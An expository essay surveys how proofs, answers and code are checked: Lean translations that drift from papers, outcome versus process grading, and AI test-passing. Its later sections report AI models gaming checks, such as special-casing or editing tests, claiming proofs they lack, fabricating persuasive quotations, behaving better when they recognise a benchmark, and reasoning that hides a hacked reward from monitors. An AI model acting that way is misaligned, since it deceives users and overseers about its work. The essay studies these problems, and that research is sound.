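A checked proof can also mislead through the text that describes it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* is a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, prompted by Buzzard's guide. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. These errors were all in the English text, which the kernels do not check.

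### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can in the version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof of more than 423,500 lines, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

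Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they don't match. One lemma bounds the derivatives of a function by the derivatives of the input function it is calculated from. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the written version requires m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean version requires m + 5, so the written lemma is stronger.

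The Lean theorem still holds. The input has derivatives of every order, so the seventh always exists, and the kernel has confirmed that the weaker lemma is enough for the final result. But the kernel has not checked the lemma printed in the paper. In a second case, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region by a measure of the fluid's speed there. The Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which also depends on how sharply the speed changes.

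A small example from Bastounis and his co-authors makes the cause clearer. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

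When an AI formalises a proof, it revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks that the code proves the theorem as stated, but no step checks whether the code follows the original reasoning. If that reasoning contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code "tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Their complaint is about the paper, which they think needs the same peer review as any other. This conclusion is reasonable, and narrower than their title may suggest. It matters most to mathematicians who want to borrow a step from the paper, since a reader who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on the prose alone.

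Villatoro (2026), in the Spanish science blog post *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, finds the mismatches unsurprising. Villatoro read the paper twice, found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places, and is sure that an AI wrote it from the finished Lean proof. If so, the paper is a translation from Lean into English, and it contains the translation errors.

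Villatoro is right that people must validate the Lean code, but they need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The post argues that a conceptual error in any one of the 423,500 lines would destroy the proof, so only a well-funded team of mathematicians could validate it. That would be true of a proof in prose, but Lean's kernel accepts each step only if it follows, so a badly chosen lemma in the middle of the proof can waste space but cannot make the final theorem false.

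### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. So r doesn't exist either, and a careful translator would refuse to continue, even though the remark looks trivial.

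Lean can still accept a translation. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. With n = 0, r is 1 and both sides of the equation are 4, so the proof passes.

A person can see that x + y = n always has a solution, but for more complicated equations, nobody may be able to tell. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether the smallest n exists. Even a program with an imaginary device for solving the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes, would fail on some equations. The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem: no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. A second theorem shows that more elaborate definitions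 make the question harder without limit. The three mathematicians call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

That summary applies to a translator that must answer in every case and never be wrong. Human translators cannot meet this standard either. A program can instead output "unknown" or write the doubtful condition into the theorem, as in "if such an n exists, then …". An author who defines something as the smallest number of a certain kind usually shows that such a number exists. Like Rice's theorem on programs, the result rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show how often a good method would fail on the mathematics people actually write.

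### How often translations go wrong

The clearest figures on this question come from a dispute over a Meta project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation. Lean users who opened the files were less impressed, according to forum posts that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Jack McCarthy checked those statements, found a fatal error in every one, and put the true share at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry, where Meta reported about 60%, and found that the parts that had succeeded seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib.

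All the declarations had passed the kernel. Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, but other AI systems did most of that checking.

These numbers do not give an error rate for autoformalisation. McCarthy's 0% is one reader's verdict on one book, and people are more likely to inspect a project that looks suspicious. The 13% for OpenAI's papers measures something else, since the code was incomplete and the company had not presented it as complete. Both figures describe systems from 2026, and newer models may do better. The Meta case does establish that a project whose proofs all pass the kernel can report 56% where a competent reader finds nothing correct.

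Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single false translation in Mathlib could invalidate everything that uses it. This is true of a wrong definition, such as one that makes 1 a prime. A theorem with a misleading name is less harmful, because later proofs can use only what the theorem states.

### What a person still has to read

For some famous theorems, the reader has very little left to read. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and Mathlib's experts have already vetted the definition of the Riemann hypothesis. There is more to read when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

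The classification of finite simple groups falls in between. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem says that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof in October 2026. The theorem's formal statement is in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. At a minute a line, reading all 5,600 lines would take a little over two working weeks.

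Buzzard considers the proof in Axiom's code by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a mistake in one definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered groups that don't belong there, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and might even be easier to prove.

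Further proofs can replace some of this reading. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a Lean proof that the library's version has exactly that many would rule out many possible errors in its definition. A person must still choose which facts to test and read their formal statements.

AI can help search for mismatches. After Bastounis and his co-authors pointed ChatGPT to the lemma, it took less than four minutes to find the discrepancy between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives, and they could confirm the finding by looking at the two passages. If ChatGPT had reported that the passages agreed, the researchers would still have had to compare them.

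## Experiments that compare grading answers with grading steps

Lean's kernel can check every step of a formal proof, but language models mostly reason in ordinary prose, which no kernel can check. People who train and test these models therefore have to choose between grading only the final answer (*outcome supervision*) and grading the steps that lead to it (*process supervision*). Researchers have compared the two since 2022, starting with school arithmetic.

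### School arithmetic, 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,700 word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it against the correct one. Judging the steps requires people, so annotators marked the first serious mistake in each solution.

One problem asks how many masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but its working included the claim that there are "2 days in a day". A program that compares only final answers would mark this solution correct.

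The DeepMind team trained copies of one large model in different ways. For outcome supervision, one copy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. For process supervision, another copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. In the test, each copy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team picked one either by majority vote on the answer or with a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions.

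| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

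The two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, although supplying a final answer takes far less work than supplying a worked solution. They differed in how often a correct answer came from reasoning with a wrong step. The rates for these reasoning errors are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if only mistakes that both annotators saw counted, and 31.7% if mistakes that either annotator saw counted.

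The reward model trained on answers was taught only whether solutions ended in the right number. Unexpectedly, its ratings of individual steps matched people's ratings 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-supervised model to score well with this reward model, instead of just matching answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

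They warn against expecting this elsewhere. In arithmetic, a bad step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages most bad steps. In other work, a bad step can increase the reward. For example, an assistant trained to raise its users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its own merits, the assistant would get no reward for making users easier to satisfy later.

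Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere. But process supervision requires a grader who understands the steps. For example, a program can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but only an expert could grade the decisions that produced it.

### Competition problems, 2023

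Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods on harder problems from mathematics competitions and found that process supervision worked clearly better. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers alone. Each reward model then picked one solution per test problem from 1,860 candidates. The one trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other.

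This finding and the arithmetic result seem to conflict because they come from different comparisons. Uesato and colleagues mainly compared ways to train the model that solves the problems, while Lightman and colleagues compared ways to choose among finished solutions. The last two rows of the table compare ways to choose among finished arithmetic solutions, and there the reward model trained on steps led by less than one percentage point instead of six.

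Several differences could explain the wider gap. The 2023 study used a stronger model and about 80 times as many step labels. Its problems also needed longer solutions, and a wrong final answer is less help in locating a mistake when a solution has more steps. Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78% may include some that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

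### Training on answers that a program can check

Outcome supervision remained attractive because it needs no human labels when a program can check the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as common in mathematics, coding, games and simulations. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The drawback of rewarding only the outcome is that the reward doesn't indicate which step led to success or failure.

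Rewards for individual steps supply that information, but they usually come from a reward model that is itself a trained network. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test or reward without achieving its purpose. A reward for the final answer is hard to hack if the program that checks the answer is trustworthy. Developers thus have to choose between a reliable check of the answer alone and a less reliable check that covers the steps.

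Later experiments have not shown either method to be better in general. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compares the two for training AI agents that analyse data. The agent rewarded only for its answers made increasingly similar attempts and stopped improving after about 200 rounds of training. When rewarded for its steps, the agent kept improving and reached 79% on a standard test of data analysis, a higher score than with rewards for answers alone.

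In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders trained only on outcomes also got better at finding faulty steps, much as the reward model had in 2022. But one based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse at judging steps late in training, even as it got better at judging answers. Training a grader only on outcomes can therefore improve its judgement of steps, but a developer has to test whether it did.

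### Right answers and wrong proofs

By early 2025 the best models matched top human contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also write proofs, giving 11 of them four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Former olympiad contestants graded the solutions, two per problem. The best model scored 30% (12.6 of 42 points), and most scored below 5%.

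People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but nearly every attempt by the models ended with a claim to have solved the problem. The exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3, which ended with a statement that it could not produce a rigorous proof.

Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. Models often worked out a few small cases, saw a pattern and asserted that it always held, which can find the right number but doesn't prove a theorem. Trainers also commonly tell models to box the final answer so that a program can find it, and many models drew boxes in proofs that needed none. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was all even numbers, but boxed only the number 2.

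When the task is to write a proof, the steps are part of the result, so grading them is an output check. However, sound checkers for prose are hard to find. Petrov and colleagues tested three language models as graders, giving each a correct solution and a marking scheme. Two of them inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from human graders. The third grader, o4-mini, came closer to the human scores but favoured solutions from models by OpenAI, its own developer, by about 41%.

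Model graders have improved since then but still fall short of people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the same six problems. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well.

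Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by having a model write a defence of every possible grade. Over 16 rounds, the same model then rated how fair the defences were, spending more rounds on the grades that looked promising. Agreement with the experts was 26% higher than with the best earlier grader.

The experts also disagreed at times. They gave exactly the same grade to only 58% of the solutions, though 85% of their grades were within a point of each other. The test is small, and mistakes that people plant may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

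### Where leading models stand now

The low scores of 2025 are out of date. The team behind MathArena, the platform that grew out of these tests, has retired its competition problems, partly because models had become too good at them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the three tests that replaced them, all drawn from recent research papers. One requires a final answer and another requires a Lean proof.

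In the third test, BrokenArXiv, a model is asked to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. Any proof it offers must be wrong, so the grader, a language model, doesn't have to find the mistake. It only has to recognise whether the response claims a proof, changes the statement without saying so, admits failure or points out that the statement is false. On a sample of 100 responses, the grader agreed with a person on 95, and in three of the other five the person was wrong.

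These are the scores of four leading models. The first two columns are from October 2026 and the last is from September.

| Model | Final answers | Responses to false claims | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

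A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7% on the false claims. Gemini 4 Argon scored far below that, even though it found more right answers than Claude Opus 5.5. A high score for answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's proofs can be believed.

The best models have become far more candid. In the August edition, none of the 168 responses that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave to false statements claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and 91 said that the model could not prove it. The model also presented all 13 of its wrong final answers as guesses. This candour saves checkers a lot of work, but a grader can confirm it only on questions whose answers are already known.

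The Lean scores are lower partly because a Lean proof gets no credit unless every step is right. The runs also cost a few dollars per problem, whereas the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days.

### When the checker is a person

Developers cannot write a program that recognises a helpful or well-argued answer, so they often rely on people's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the original model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

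In one task a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own. The researchers knew the right answers and could measure how often people accepted wrong ones:

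| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the reward model made for the question task, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. Guessing at random between the two answers would have given an error rate of about 50%.

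Evaluators said they were persuaded by the trained model's fabricated quotations and statistics, which sounded authoritative, and by its consistent arguments for its answer. The untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their outputs misled people far less often.

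### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. For roughly 87% of the questions, the remaining text contained too little information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The model being trained could seldom do more than guess an answer and argue well for it.

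They fixed the version that used the general reward model by supplying the full passages and switching to a newer model that could read them. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators face the same limits. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper did not mention this and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment measured how strongly ordinary training produces that effect.

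Their criticism is convincing for the question task, but it doesn't invalidate all of the evidence. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected about a third of the problems. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had caused the training to go wrong. The evaluators were missing facts too, because they had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over ten.

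Together, the two studies suggest that access to the facts matters more than whether the reward comes from human ratings. The same general kind of reward model led to persuasive but empty answers when it lacked the passage, and to better answers when it had the passage.

### Sound checkers and persuadable ones

A checker is persuadable if a change in presentation can alter its verdict while the correctness of the work stays the same. Confident wording can persuade a hurried reader or a language model, but it has no effect on Lean's kernel or a program that compares two numbers. These programs are limited instead by what they are specified to check. The program that compared Tyrion's 12 with the right answer made no mistake, but its specification did not mention the steps.

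A grader that accepts some wrong solutions is less reliable than its error rate suggests when it is used to select from many attempts at a hard problem. Suppose a grader accepts every right solution and 1% of the wrong ones. On a test where half of 1,000 solutions are right, it accepts 500 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 99% of what it accepts is right. Now suppose a model solves a very hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. The same grader accepts that one solution and about ten wrong ones. Training on the accepted solutions would mostly teach the model to make the kinds of mistakes this grader misses, and the grader would then accept more than 1% of the wrong solutions. A sound checker never accepts a wrong solution, so it avoids this problem however many attempts the model makes.

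*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward for shifting a listener's beliefs. In a set of games called Old Bailey, a model facing a stubborn listener made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 rounds. The reward did not specifically favor lying, but nothing in it discouraged lying.

### Reading a model's reasoning

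Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Reading it is a process audit that can expose cheating an output check misses. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to the model's actions and outputs. The reasoning sometimes included an explicit plan to cheat. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several studies in which training a model against such a monitor made its reasoning less informative.

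The steps of a proof can serve its reader if they are valid, even if the author found the theorem by another route, but a monitor needs the reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the output. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may take place inside the network and never appear in the text.

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Models have often followed such hints without mentioning them. Researchers also alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on the content of that reasoning.

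Hints make a monitor's job too easy, because it can see the hint in the question and look for it in the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt therefore gave two copies of a model identical questions and changed only the reward during training. One copy earned its reward for doing the task as stated, and the other for doing something else:

- The instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it.
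- The model had to score two responses that people liked equally, but the flawed reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini.
- The model had to write a correct program, but the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Three models trained on the flawed rewards learned to pursue them in 87% of cases on average. A monitor that read the question and the reasoning, but not the final output, flagged only 18% of those cases. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. The monitor missed most cases because the models' reasoning discussed the instructions they had received, not the reward they were trained on.

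An output check would have worked better here than the audit, since a word counter catches every answer that is too long. But it only helps someone who already knows that length is the problem. Monitors are most useful when nobody has thought of the right test, which is also when a misleading chain of thought does the most damage.

Yan and Hewitt also measured whether the monitor could tell which reward a model had been trained on. They multiplied the share of responses it flagged from wrongly rewarded models by the share it left unflagged from properly trained models. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25. The average score was 0.17. It was low partly because the monitor flagged responses sparingly, whereas random guessing would flag half of the properly trained models' responses.

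They then made the reasoning more informative without knowing the flaw in advance. They collected outputs that had earned different rewards during training and had a language model guess what had been rewarded. They gave each guess to an untrained model as an instruction and kept the one that raised its reward most. Training the model with this guess in its prompt raised the monitoring scores by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the measure. In the programming task, the reasoning now included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution", and a developer reading this would know exactly which reward to repair.

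## Software: passing tests, human review and proofs of code

Software is easier to check than most written work because people can run it and see what it does. *Tests* run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A *maintainer*, someone responsible for a project, reads a proposed change (a *pull request*) and decides whether to merge it. For a small amount of software, someone also proves that the code meets a formal specification. All three are output checks, because they need only the finished code.

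### Passing the listed tests

Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and writes three tests for it. Here is a candidate, followed by the tests:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)
assert is_leap(2000)
```

The function returns "true" if the year is divisible by 4. It passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. By the 3/n rule, a tester who picked years at random would need about 400 of them for a 95% chance of finding the mistake, while one who knew the calendar would try 1900 at once.

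Another function passes by listing the expected answers:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

Programmers call this *special-casing*. The function is useless, but it passes all three tests, as a correct one would. A test for 2028 would expose it, unless the function's author knew about that test in advance.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

When an AI system passes a test, a developer may not know whether it solved the problem or special-cased the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by using tests that contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that recognises primes, while a test requires the function to return "false" for 7. Code can pass only by violating the instructions, perhaps with a line that handles 7 separately. The instructions also tell the model to stop and report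 any flawed test, so the ideal score is zero.

Researchers altered 103 programming puzzles and 349 repair tasks. The repair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has one version with a wrong expected value and another with two contradictory tests. When one expected value was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles.

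Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote functions that tracked how many times they had been called and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that it could match two different expected values.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and call for a human reduced its cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks from 54% to 9%. On the contradictory puzzles, its rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest.

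Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the puzzles with three newer models from Anthropic:

| Model | Cheated when one value was wrong | Cheated on all impossible puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 1.7% |

The overall rates are half as high because no model passed a puzzle with contradictory tests. In a set of 60 puzzles, Sonnet cheated on 22. It cheated on 6 when the instructions included "This session is recorded" and on 1 when they included a plain rule against special-casing tests. It solved the ordinary puzzles just as often.

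Ghosh also asked the models for a report after they had finished. In all 55 reports on cheated puzzles, the models admitted the special case. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases. Developers can therefore learn a lot by asking, at least when the model has no strong reason to hide what it did.

### One model, several cheating rates

A low cheating rate on one benchmark does not show that a model is honest in general. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on about 30% of them, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 10%. On one task, however, Fable 5.2 normally took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on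 Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use.

Working in a team can also change a model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat.

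Older models vary as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Cheating can make a test useless for measuring ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it handled the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the higher figure counts successful cheats as successes. METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

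### What maintainers reject

Code can also pass its tests without gaming them and still be unfit to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average, drawn from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the project developers' own tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge.

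Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that getting a passing submission ready to merge would take a person 26 minutes on average. These are rough judgements about very few submissions, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

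METR (2026) corrected this in a larger study. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even good human work often failed this review.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after this adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when measured by maintainers' decisions.

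The maintainers rejected many changes for their style, but some did not fix the issue and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests had therefore missed functional faults as well as style problems. However, unlike human contributors, the models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

The newest model in that study is more than a year old. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that places agents in a simulated company. Each of its 101 assignments involves 26 simulated colleagues, who know different and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

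Some of that gap may be arithmetic. If an assignment had five tests and an agent had an independent 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all five only 10% of the time. The METR study is better evidence of what tests miss, because the maintainers in it reviewed changes that had already passed their tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request may check for one solution and reject other valid ones. METR looked for this problem by showing maintainers some changes that had failed the automatic tests. The maintainers found an acceptable change for only one of 27 issues, though METR had not chosen these cases at random. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed".

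### What reviewers let through

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and reviewers have to decide which changes to accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews and sandboxes among the company's blocking safeguards. A review works as a safeguard only if the reviewers notice what is wrong with the code.

Evidence from open-source projects suggests that checks before merging miss more problems in AI-written code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five AI coding agents and 5,044 merged human changes from the same projects and period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. About 70% of the fixes to an agent's merged changes came from the same agent.

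Barnett's comparison does not show how much of the difference is the reviewers' fault. Agents may receive different kinds of tasks, and people may fix small defects more readily when an agent can do the work. Reviewers inside a laboratory may also be more or less careful than volunteers. But all these changes had passed review, so a merge does not prove that the code works.

AI can also help with reviewing. In Ghosh's experiment, an AI judge caught all 55 special cases and flagged only 5 of 202 honest solutions, though the puzzles were short and the cheats were obvious. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2025 caught 86–89% of the cheats on puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger repair tasks.

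The monitor missed one cheat involving a database setting with an old name and a new name. The task was to stop using the old name, but the altered test required the program to prefer it. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and justified this as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. A human reviewer with little time might have accepted it too, since keeping old settings working is usually good practice.

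Rejecting a bad change may not be enough if other agents can still see it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the team's record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

### A compiler with a proof

A proof can cover every input, including those that no tester or reviewer thought of. The specification for the leap-year function could require it to return "true" exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. Nobody could prove that the version that checks only for divisibility by 4 meets this specification, and trying to would lead to a counterexample such as 1900.

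The best evidence that such proofs work in practice comes from compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so nobody had to know the right output in advance.

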